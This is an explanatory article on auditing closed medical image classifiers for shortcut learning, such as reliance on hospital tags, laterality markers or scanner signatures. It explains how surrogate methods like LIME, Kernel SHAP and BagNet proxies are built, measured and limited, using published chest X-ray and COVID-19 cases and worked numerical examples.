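# Auditing closed medical image classifiers for shortcut learning with surrogate models

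## Why closed diagnostic models are audited through simpler ones

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, and scores how likely a disease is. Developers train it on thousands of images that already have a diagnosis. Some classifiers do well in testing by responding to a hospital's text tag or a particular scanner's noise, which happened to accompany the disease in the training images, rather than to signs of the disease.

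Someone with access to a classifier's weights and internal activations can look for shortcut learning directly, by tracing which parts of an image drive the score. An outside auditor often can observe only the classifier's outputs, in which case the classifier is called a *closed model*, or black box. The auditor can then build a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the closed one or learns the same task, and inspect that instead. The surrogate's value depends on whether the original behaves in the same way, which the auditor has to check.

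### From scan to score

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a typical one, a DenseNet-121 with almost seven million adjustable weights. The software first shrinks the radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels. Layers of small filters then pass over it, the early ones responding to edges and texture, the later ones to larger patterns. At the end stands a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of activations, numbers for how strongly each learned pattern is present in that region. In the commonest design the network averages each activation over the 49 cells and forms a weighted sum:

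*s* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

Here *a*₁ is the average of the first activation, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The score is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which lies between 0 and 1. This makes *s* the log-odds of disease. At *s* = 0 the score is 0.5, and each extra unit of *s* multiplies the odds by about 2.7. To give a yes-or-no answer, the software compares the score with a threshold.

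The averaging treats a cell over the lung the same as a cell over the corner of the film. If a metal letter in the corner helped predict the diagnosis during training, its pattern gets a weight too.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as a property of the data, in which the label correlates with a feature irrelevant to the task. A shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. In diagnosis, then, a *shortcut* is a feature that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A tag that only one hospital prints may predict the label very well and still be harmless if the model ignores it.

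Some spurious correlations arise from clinical practice itself. Clinicians order portable X-rays for patients too ill to leave their beds, so portable images show disease more often in any hospital, as the blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* explains. Others come from how researchers gathered the images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as typical sources.

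The usual test does not catch any of this. Developers set aside a random share of patients before training and measure the model's accuracy on them afterwards. This detects a model that has merely memorised its training images, but the set-aside images come from the same hospitals. If the tag appeared with the disease in the training images, it also does in the test images, so a model that relies on the tag scores well on both.

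### Two early cases

Zech and colleagues measured how large that credit can be. They collected 158,323 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of model on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

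| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images. On images from either hospital alone, it did about as well as the model trained only on that hospital, so nearly all of the gain came from comparing patients across hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images and only 20% of the others. Ranking the test images only by hospital gives an AUC of 0.861.

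In Indiana the pooled model scored 0.815, no worse than the other two models. So the shortcut had inflated the internal score without obviously damaging the model, though the Indiana estimates are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia images. A further experiment showed damage more clearly. The team drew training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

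Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without an error in 6,254 images. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images themselves that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were archived with black and white reversed.

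The COVID-19 pandemic then produced a more extreme case. Many published detectors were trained on data in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a detector of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Its 408 positive radiographs came from figures in scientific papers and assorted websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. For comparison, they assembled a second dataset in which both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain.

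On new images from their own dataset, both sets of models had AUCs above 0.99. When each set was tested on the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70, roughly halving the margin over guessing. The regional dataset, which they had expected to be safer, did not prevent the drop. Simpler networks had the same gap. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so a mismatch between the datasets' labels is an unlikely explanation.

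To find out what the models relied on, the team made heatmaps showing how much each part of an image contributed to the score. These often highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. The team then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. In the pair they illustrate, the negative image's log-odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the score from about one in a million to almost one half. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker swap did, and only about four raised the negative image's score by more. This is direct evidence that the models relied on the markers, though the researchers had trained these models themselves.

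Testing at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had entered from the front or the back, in both datasets. If either feature correlates with the diagnosis in both places, a model can use it and still pass the external test.

Both cases are in the past, and neither involved a product in routine use. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the COVID-19 team worked, reported DeGrave's view that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but its purpose there was unclear.

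The usual way of testing diagnostic models can still hide their faults. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) examined their own system for grading liver scarring on 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. One component, a random forest that used measurements of shape and texture, detected cirrhosis on the third scanner with an AUC of 0.726 when its training data included examinations from all three scanners. When it was trained without the third scanner, its AUC there fell to 0.171, which means it mostly ranked patients in the wrong order. The cause was a software error that had left the cropped liver image empty in 115 examinations. This bug is not a proven shortcut, but the usual test hid it in the same way it hides shortcuts, by including examinations from the test scanner in the training data.

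### Local and diffuse artefacts

A *site-specific artefact* is an image feature that reveals which hospital, department or device produced the image. The share of the image that the artefact takes up matters a great deal to an auditor.

Some artefacts are local, such as text tags like PORTABLE, laterality markers, black borders and, in CT, the table under the patient. Chest drains are also local, although they are a trace of treatment rather than of a site. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse, and then miss untreated patients. The collapsed-lung classifiers trained in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) had an AUC of 0.85 when every positive test image showed a drain and 0.77 when none did, with no drains in the negative images in either test. The gap is consistent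 with a model that partly relies on the drain, but patients with and without drains may differ in other ways. Such doubts are easier to settle for local artefacts than for most others, because an auditor can cover them, cut them out or paste them into other images.

Diffuse artefacts have no outline. One example is the *scanner signature*, the pattern of noise, sharpness and grey levels that each device and its software leave across the whole picture. Zech and colleagues tested how many of the 49 grid cells in an NIH image were each enough for the network to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. The average was 36, so the network could identify the images without the metal markers, although the markers helped.

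Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, isolated two parts of such a signature, sharpness and contrast. They altered only one of these in half of a set of normal chest X-rays, then trained networks to tell the altered images from the rest. Because the X-rays showed no disease, the networks could learn only the alteration. Applied to COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, the sharpness network separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast network with 0.81. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections. Another, trained on images that a single health system had collected over one period, scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside ones. Disease also affects contrast and sharpness, so this kind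 of artefact cannot simply be removed, and a heatmap spread evenly over the chest may not look suspicious.

Real images often mix the two kinds of artefact. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached small classifiers to successive layers of MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and medical text. Patterns consistent with drains appeared in the late layers, and patterns consistent with scanner noise appeared earlier. But one of the two makes of scanner also stamped an "R" in the corner, and the test images from that make included only four collapsed lungs, so the researchers could not tell which kind of artefact was responsible. The drain effect was also small, with an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. The method also requires access to the model's layers, which a closed model does not give.

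### What an auditor has to work with

Here *f* is the closed model and *f*(*x*) is its score on an image *x*. A *query* is one image submitted to *f* together with the returned score. Some systems return only a label, which depends on whether *f*(*x*) reaches a threshold, so an auditor can miss large changes in the score. In the marker swap above, with a threshold of 0.5, neither image would have changed its label, because the negative image's score stayed just below the threshold and the positive image's score stayed far above it. The log-odds nevertheless moved by almost 14 for the negative image and almost 6 for the positive one.

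Labels alone can understate what a model recognises. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) moved a classifier from NIH images to Stanford images. The share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that it flagged fell from 0.424 to 0.008, although its scores still separated patients with oedema from those without, with an AUC above 0.82. An auditor who saw only the labels would think the model could no longer recognise oedema, but the scores show that much of the drop came from the threshold.

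Contract, cost or time may limit the number of queries, and a careful test uses them up quickly. DeGrave's control of 1,000 random patches takes about 1,000 queries per image. An auditor may also have all, some or none of the training data. Records of site and scanner are easy to overlook. The NIH collection does not record which of its X-rays were portable, so nobody can fully check the suspicion about portable X-rays there. Pritha and colleagues could hold back one scanner's examinations because they knew which scanner had made each one.

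### Three kinds of surrogate

Write *g* for the surrogate. What the auditor has largely decides which kind of *g* is possible.

A *local surrogate* explains one score on one image. The auditor makes many altered copies of the image, typically by hiding different regions, submits each copy to *f*, and fits a simple formula *g* that predicts the score from which regions were visible. The regions with the largest weights in *g* affected the score most for that image and close variants of it. LIME, one of the heatmap methods that Chapagai and colleagues tested, works this way. The method requires no training data, but it does require many queries per image, preferably ones that return scores, and a system that accepts altered images.

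To build a *distilled surrogate*, the auditor submits a large set of different images to *f* and trains *g* to reproduce the scores. The trained *g* describes *f* over a whole population of patients. The images don't need diagnostic labels, because *f* supplies the targets, but they should resemble the images on which the auditor wants to judge *f*.

A *proxy* needs no queries. The auditor trains *g* on the same task and data as *f*, using the original diagnoses as labels instead of *f*'s scores. This requires the training data or something very close to it. The auditor learns which shortcuts the data make available to a model of *g*'s design, but *f* may not have taken the same ones.

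The COVID-19 audit was close to a proxy study because it used stand-ins for the original models. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, research groups had published instructions for making their models but not the trained models. Because training involves chance, the same instructions can produce a range of different models. DeGrave and Janizek therefore built a representative detector and varied it to produce hundreds of open models, which were no simpler than the originals.

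An audit of this sort has to answer three easily confused questions: whether *g* matches *f*'s outputs, whether *g* uses the artefact, and whether *f* uses it. The first concerns *fidelity*, which auditors measure on a stated set of images. High fidelity does not prove that the two models reach their outputs in the same way. The second question is usually the easiest to answer, because *g* is open to inspection. For the published COVID-19 detectors, there was convincing evidence that the rebuilt models used artefacts. Their fidelity went unmeasured because there were no trained originals to compare them with, so the claim that any particular published detector used artefacts remained a well-founded suspicion.

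Showing that *f* could have used the artefact is not enough to answer yes to the third question. Pritha and colleagues could recover the scanner from every internal representation they tested, with AUCs from 0.857 to 0.998, yet the strength of that signal did not predict how well a model would do on a new scanner. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it, and recommends changing the suspected factor while leaving the clinical content alone, then checking whether the prediction changes. An auditor who is allowed to submit edited images can run this test on a closed model using only queries.

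## Local surrogates fitted to masked copies of one image

An auditor who does not yet suspect a particular artefact can fit a local surrogate to see which parts of a scan affect the closed model's score. The best-known such method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced for classifiers of text, tables and images.

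*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration of LIME on a deliberately planted shortcut. A classifier was trained on photographs in which the wolves always stood in snow and the huskies never did. It then mistook a husky in snow for a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow rather than the animal.

### From masked copies to a heatmap

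LIME first divides the scan into segments, usually patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. SLIC, a common algorithm for this, clusters pixels by colour and position into roughly the number of segments the auditor chooses. A list *z* of *m* binary values, one for each segment, describes one copy of the scan, with *z*₁ = 1 if the first segment is visible and *z*₁ = 0 if it is hidden. With 15 segments there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible copies.

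The auditor draws a random sample of these lists, makes the copies by painting over the hidden segments, and submits each copy to the closed model. Write *f*(*z*) for the score that comes back. Copies with little hidden resemble the original scan most, so they get more weight:

π(*z*) = e^(−*D*²/*σ*²)

*D* is the distance between the copy's list and a list of all ones. With the usual Euclidean distance, *D*² is the number of hidden segments. The kernel width *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls as more of the scan is hidden.

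The surrogate is a linear formula in the switches:

*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ

LIME chooses the coefficients that make the following sum, taken over all sampled copies, as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

The first part is weighted least squares. The second, Ω, penalises complicated formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to limit the number of segments in *g*, and the limit was ten in their photograph example. Their program picks the segments and then fits the coefficients.

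A coefficient of 0.3 means that revealing the segment raises the score by about 0.3, averaged over the sampled copies. Colouring each segment by its coefficient produces a heatmap. Since each heatmap covers only one image, Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed SP-LIME, which selects a small set of representative images to explain.

They also named two limits. First, the method cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because no single segment contains the tint. It misses scanner signatures for the same reason. Second, a linear formula may fit the classifier badly even close to the original image.

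### A worked example

Suppose a chest X-ray has two segments, a laterality marker and the lungs. Four queries then cover every combination of masked and visible segments. The scores below, for two closed models, are invented.

| Visible segments | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and lungs | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lungs only | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Marker only | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If all four copies have equal weight, a segment's coefficient is the average change in score when that segment appears. In model A, revealing the marker adds 0.5 to the score whether or not the lungs are visible, and revealing the lungs adds 0.2 whether or not the marker is visible. The surrogate is 0.2 + 0.5 × marker + 0.2 × lungs, which reproduces all four scores exactly. On this image, the marker affects the model's score more than the lungs do.

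In model B, revealing the marker adds 0.6 when the lungs are visible but 0.1 when they are not. The marker's coefficient is the average, 0.35, and the lungs get the same coefficient. A heatmap would show two equal, separate contributions, although most of the score depends on the marker and the lungs appearing together.

The usual measure of local fidelity gives some warning of this. It is

*R*² = 1 − Σ[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² / Σ[*f*(*z*) − *f̄*]²

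where *f̄* is the average of the closed model's scores. A perfect surrogate has an *R*² of 1, and one that does no better than always answering *f̄* has an *R*² of 0. For model B the surrogate is 0.075 + 0.35 × marker + 0.35 × lungs, which misses every score by 0.125. The two sums are 0.0625 and 0.3075, so *R*² is about 0.80. That sounds respectable for a formula that leaves out the main fact about the model.

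Unequal weights change the coefficients for model B. With *σ* = 1 in LIME's formula, both rise from 0.35 to about 0.47. As *σ* shrinks further, they approach 0.6, the drop in score when only one segment is removed from the intact image. These values are all valid but measure different things, so an auditor who reports one should also report the kernel width, *σ*.

LIME also accepts yes-or-no outputs, but these can hide a region's contribution. With a threshold of 0.5, model A outputs yes whenever the marker is visible and no otherwise. The marker's coefficient becomes 1 and the lungs' becomes 0, even though the lungs contribute to the model's score.

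### Kernel SHAP and Squaregrid

Kernel SHAP keeps the masked copies and the linear formula but drops the penalty Ω and changes the weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the weight of a copy with *k* of its *m* segments visible:

π(*z*) = (*m* − 1) / [*C*(*m*, *k*) × *k* × (*m* − *k*)]

*C*(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* segments out of *m*. With 15 segments, a copy that shows or hides only one segment has about 1,700 times the weight of a copy that shows seven, whereas LIME gives nearly empty copies almost no weight. The formula above gives infinite weight to the intact scan and the fully masked one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that programs handle this by forcing the surrogate to match the closed model exactly on those two images.

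With these weights the coefficients are Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that segment is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the segments one at a time. Lundberg and Lee proved that only these coefficients meet three conditions together. The coefficients and the constant add up to the score of the intact image. A feature absent from the original input gets a coefficient of zero. If the model changes so that a segment contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its coefficient does not fall.

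LIME sets its weights by a rule of thumb, and they break the first condition, the third or both. In the example, the equally weighted surrogate predicted 0.775 for model B's intact image instead of 0.9. Kernel SHAP predicts 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.9. However, its two coefficients are again equal, and it predicts 0.55 for the copies with one visible segment, which really score 0.3. Kernel SHAP divides a joint effect among the segments by a principled rule, but its coefficients don't show that the effect is joint. Its guarantees also don't cover how often it will find an artefact. Measuring that requires experiments with planted shortcuts.

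The choice of weights matters more when the image has more segments. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the Shapley weights and LIME's usual ones divide non-linear effects among features quite differently. Computing exact Shapley values requires every possible masked copy, but in practice the auditor samples a small share of them, so Kernel SHAP, like LIME, returns an estimate that varies from run to run.

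Squaregrid changes the segments instead of the weights. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in COVID CT-Scan Classifiers* (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva, 2021) uses it to avoid tuning a segmentation algorithm. It divides the image into square grids of several sizes, with divisions in powers of two, runs LIME on each grid and adds up the results. This takes longer than one LIME run and gives a blurrier picture. The researchers centred the grids so that any ill-fitting cells fell at the edges, on the assumption that the interesting regions lie near the middle. This suits finding lungs better than finding tags and markers, which are often at the edge.

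### Heatmaps of COVID-19 classifiers

The same study applied LIME, Squaregrid and other heatmap methods to classifiers that detect COVID-19 in CT images. The 746 images, 349 showing COVID-19 and 397 not, came from published papers. Some of the positive images still had letters and coloured marks from the papers' annotations. The researchers trained the classifiers themselves, so the models were not closed, but LIME and Squaregrid used only the classifiers' outputs. For LIME, the researchers set SLIC to about 15 segments because this generally separated the lungs from the background in preliminary tests.

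A VGG16, an older type of convolutional network, seemed the most affected by artefacts. On an image with a red "D" in the upper left, LIME and Squaregrid highlighted the region of the letter. RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the scores they produce, and two methods that use the network's internals highlighted it too. On images without coloured marks, the VGG16's heatmaps often concentrated on the bottom of the picture, where the table under the patient was visible.

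Two versions of another network, DenseNet169, differed more sharply, although both had a test accuracy of 0.803. On the image with the red "D", one version's heatmaps centred on the letter and the other's on the lungs, and the researchers give more than 20 further examples. They suggest that a very small gain in validation accuracy can go with a drastic change in what a network has learned. But the two validation accuracies, 0.898 and 0.907, differ by one image out of 118, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy did not distinguish the two versions. The version with heatmaps on the letter had the higher test AUC, 0.880 against 0.830.

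Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye. They did not report how well the LIME surrogates fitted, how much the heatmaps varied between LIME runs, or how removing only the letter affected the scores. When they averaged the outputs of four networks, RISE highlighted the letter more, while Squaregrid highlighted the lungs more in the same image. Five methods agreed on the VGG16, which makes its reliance on the letter quite plausible, but the evidence is weaker where the methods disagreed.

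### Measuring fidelity and stability

Later work has tried to replace visual judgement with measurement. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) surveyed LIME's many variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* and sorted the problems these variants address into five kinds: explanations that are not specific enough to the case, poor fidelity, poor readability, instability and slowness. A variant that fixes one of these problems can make another worse.

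Most studies measure fidelity by *R*². To measure stability, the auditor repeats LIME on the same image with new randomly masked copies and compares the coefficients. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the segments in two runs, and Kendall's *W* does the same for several runs at once. Cosine similarity compares the coefficients themselves. The Jaccard index takes the most important segments from each of two runs and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either. All four measures equal 1 for perfect agreement, but lower values are not comparable from one measure to another.

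Results from tabular data, where each case is a row of measurements instead of an image, show most clearly that a surrogate can be stable without being faithful. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) explained a neural network on eight tabular datasets. Ordinary linear LIME had a stability of at least 0.98 on all of them, measured by cosine similarity, but its fidelity, measured by *R*², ranged from 0.243 to 0.886. On California housing data, stability was 0.999 and *R*² only 0.297, so the linear surrogate gave nearly the same poor approximation every time. A stable heatmap is therefore not necessarily a good one, but instability is a reason to run more queries before drawing any conclusion.

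### The choice of segments

The most relevant evidence on segments comes from scanned documents, where, as in radiographs, small pieces of text can reveal the label. In RVL-CDIP, a public collection of 400,000 scanned pages, many documents carry identification codes specific to their class, and earlier studies found that classifiers rely on them. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on this collection and ran LIME with different kinds of segments on invoices, budgets and forms.

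They compared SLIC and Quickshift, another algorithm that groups similar pixels, with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. Besides measuring stability and *R*², they checked whether the supposedly important segments affected the score. In one check, they started from a masked page, restored the segments in order of importance and averaged the score along the way. In the other, they started from the intact page and hid the segments in the same order.

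| Segments | Stability (Spearman) | Fidelity (*R*²) | Score while restoring (higher is better) | Score while hiding (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
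| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The text boxes did best overall, but even their surrogate left over 40% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Part of their lead may also come from leaving out the rest of the page. When the rest of the page was added as one more segment, the score while restoring fell from 0.764 to 0.179. Blacking out the whole background probably disturbs the classifier a great deal, and the boxes-only version never blacks it out.

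Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. With text boxes as segments, LIME ranked the identification code as the most important segment on 15 of them. With SLIC segments, LIME placed the code in its top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and the code's average rank on the other 10 was about 39. An auditor using SLIC alone would therefore have missed this shortcut on most of these pages. SLIC tends to merge a small code with the paper around it, which dilutes the code's effect. The comparison somewhat favors text boxes, because the researchers chose the 15 pages where text boxes had succeeded and did not count pages where only SLIC found the code.

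In the CT study, about 15 segments had to cover the whole picture. Segments of that size can separate lungs from background, but a small letter may well share a segment with its surroundings. Very fine segments might isolate the letter, but they increase the number of coefficients to estimate, and in the document study the finest grid was less stable than SLIC. A 4 × 4 grid is very stable, but it can't locate anything more precisely than a sixteenth of the page. An auditor of radiographs could instead draw separate segments around every visible tag, marker and tube and use larger ones elsewhere. This would help only with artefacts that the auditor or a text detector can already find.

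### The fill colour

A masked segment has to be filled with something, and the closed model responds to the fill. A black fill on a radiograph may look like the black border on one hospital's images. A grey fill over a grey area may hide almost nothing. In pathology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch of solid colour does not look like tissue and so distorts the result.

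In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used LIME to explain a classifier of everyday photographs. They tried eight fill colours for the masked segments, including black, the segment's average colour and the average colour of its neighbours. In a photograph that the classifier labelled "band-aid", none of the eight led LIME to rank the plaster as the most important segment. They say such failures can occur because the fill closely resembles what it covers or because the outline of the painted area reveals what was there. A letter-shaped marker could therefore remain recognisable after masking if the segment follows its edges exactly.

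Their repair fills the gaps with an inpainting network, which generates plausible content from the surrounding picture. But the network can restore a masked object if the mask leaves traces of it. In one example, a mask left traces at the edges of three rose hips, and the network painted the rose hips back in. Enlarging the mask by a few pixels solved the problem in that case.

On 100 photographs, inpainting with masks enlarged by three pixels improved the average score for how compactly the heatmap captured the decisive area from −1.625 to −1.816 (lower is better). Explanations were slightly less stable, with a Kendall's *W* over ten runs per image of 0.852 for inpainting with masks enlarged by five pixels, compared with 0.889 for ordinary LIME. Lindl and colleagues suggest this is because what fills a hidden segment now depends on which other segments are hidden. Each explanation also took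 about 12 seconds instead of 4.

The inpainting network was trained on photographs of places and faces. An auditor of scans would need one trained on scans, and would have to check its output. A network trained on images from the hospital under suspicion might restore the tag that the auditor was trying to hide.

### Kernel width and number of queries

The kernel width determines which copies count, and the default may be a poor choice. For tabular data, LIME's default is ¾√*n*, where *n* is the number of features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider this too wide to be truly local. They measured the surrogate's error (the root mean square difference between its outputs and the closed model's probabilities) at six widths. For a neural network on a wine dataset, the error was 0.064 at a width of 0.1, 0.499 at the default and 0.811 at a width of 4. Probabilities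 only range from 0 to 1, so the last surrogate was useless. But for one classifier of liver patients, a wider kernel worked better, with an error of 0.449 at a width of 0.3 and 0.023 at a width of 4.

A narrow kernel also wastes queries. Suppose that an image has 15 segments and the program hides each with a probability of one half. Among 1,000 random copies, on average fewer than one will have exactly one hidden segment. With *σ* = 1, such a copy would have a weight of 0.37, while a copy with seven hidden segments would have a weight below 0.001. The whole fit then depends on a handful of copies, and the next run, with a different handful, may give a different heatmap. An auditor can avoid this by deliberately including copies with few hidden segments.

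More queries make explanations more stable, but how many are enough depends on the number of segments. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of copies from 100 to 8,000 and found that LIME stabilized with fewer copies when it had fewer, better-structured segments. For photographs, Lindl and colleagues give 1,000 copies per image as typical. At that rate, explaining 100 scans takes 100,000 queries, and repeating each explanation ten times to measure its stability takes a million. A limit on queries may therefore prevent auditors from measuring whether the heatmaps are stable enough to trust.

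### Repairs tested on tables

Several recent methods greatly improve fidelity by replacing the linear formula or choosing the altered copies differently. All the results in this part come from tabular data.

Shrestha and colleagues drew samples only from near the case, instead of sampling widely and giving distant samples less weight. They then fitted a formula whose slopes can change at chosen points. Over five datasets and three types of classifier, the error was on average 64.8% lower than with LIME. It was also 32% lower than with LEMON, an earlier method that had already improved the sampling but kept a linear surrogate. Much of the gain over LIME therefore seems to come from better sampling.

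Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used a small decision tree with softened thresholds as the surrogate. Its *R*² was higher than linear LIME's on seven of the eight datasets, and on the California housing data it rose from 0.297 to 0.960. On the eighth, it fell from 0.865 to 0.713. Stability was slightly lower throughout, and on one dataset it dropped from 0.980 to 0.816. They argue that such variation may help reveal more faithful explanations. For an audit it is mostly a drawback, because someone deciding whether a model uses a tag needs the same answer each time the analysis is run.

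*ABLE* (2025), by Khadka, Lei and colleagues, instead fits the surrogate to pairs of slightly altered cases that lie just on either side of the point where the classifier changes its answer. On six datasets with three networks each, LIME's average *R*² was 0.502, and those of the four versions of ABLE ranged from 0.831 to 0.906. Only the version with 0.831 works without access to the model's internals, so only that figure applies to a closed model. That version took about 20 times as long as LIME. Its stability, measured by the Jaccard index of the top five features after a slight change to the case, was 0.901 against LIME's 0.878. The *R*² figures are not strictly comparable, because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on cases from its own neighbourhood.

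All three teams leave images to future work. Moving from tables to images is a considerable step, because a table may have a dozen columns that already mean something, whereas an image has thousands of pixels. The smallest change that flips an image classifier's answer is often faint noise spread over the whole picture, from which an auditor could learn little about whether the model used the marker or the lungs.

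## Patch-based proxies and the transfer of their findings

LIME and Kernel SHAP can take a thousand or more queries to explain one image. An auditor who has the closed model's training data can use fewer queries by training an easily interpreted proxy on that data, looking for shortcuts in the proxy, and querying the closed model only to check whether it responds to the same features. The main proxy of this kind is BagNet, a network that scores small patches of an image separately and averages the scores.

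### How BagNet scores an image

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, derived BagNet from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They shrank its *receptive field*, the area of the image that can influence one local output. The receptive field normally grows from layer to layer because each filter combines neighbouring outputs of the previous layer. Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, put the final receptive field of a ResNet-50 at 427 by 427 pixels, which is larger than the 224-pixel images that such networks often take. A cell in the final grid over the corner of a radiograph can therefore respond to anything in the picture. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which keeps the receptive field at 9, 17 or 33 pixels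 across, depending on the version.

BagNet then computes its score as many ordinary networks do, by averaging each activation over all positions and forming a weighted sum. Both steps are linear, so their order makes no difference. The network can form the weighted sum for each patch first and average afterwards:

*s*ᵢ = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ᵢ + *w*₂*a*₂ᵢ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖᵢ

*s* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

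Here *a*₁ᵢ is the first activation for patch *i*, *s*ᵢ is that patch's score, and *n* is the number of patches. A positive score is evidence for the disease, and a negative score is evidence against it.

BagNet's heatmap is the grid of patch scores. These are the same numbers that the network averages, whereas LIME's heatmap comes from a fitted formula that may fit badly. Patch *i* adds *s*ᵢ/*n* to the log-odds regardless of the rest of the image, and only these patch contributions enter the total. Swapping the two steps also works in an ordinary network, and a common heatmap method relies on this. But in an ordinary network each cell's score can depend on the whole image, so it cannot be attributed to one location.

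The heatmap gives each patch's exact contribution, but it does not show what in the patch produced the score, because the layers that turn 33 by 33 pixels into a number are as opaque as those of any other network. The heatmap also does not predict the effect of covering a patch, because the covered patch gets a new score, which may not be zero.

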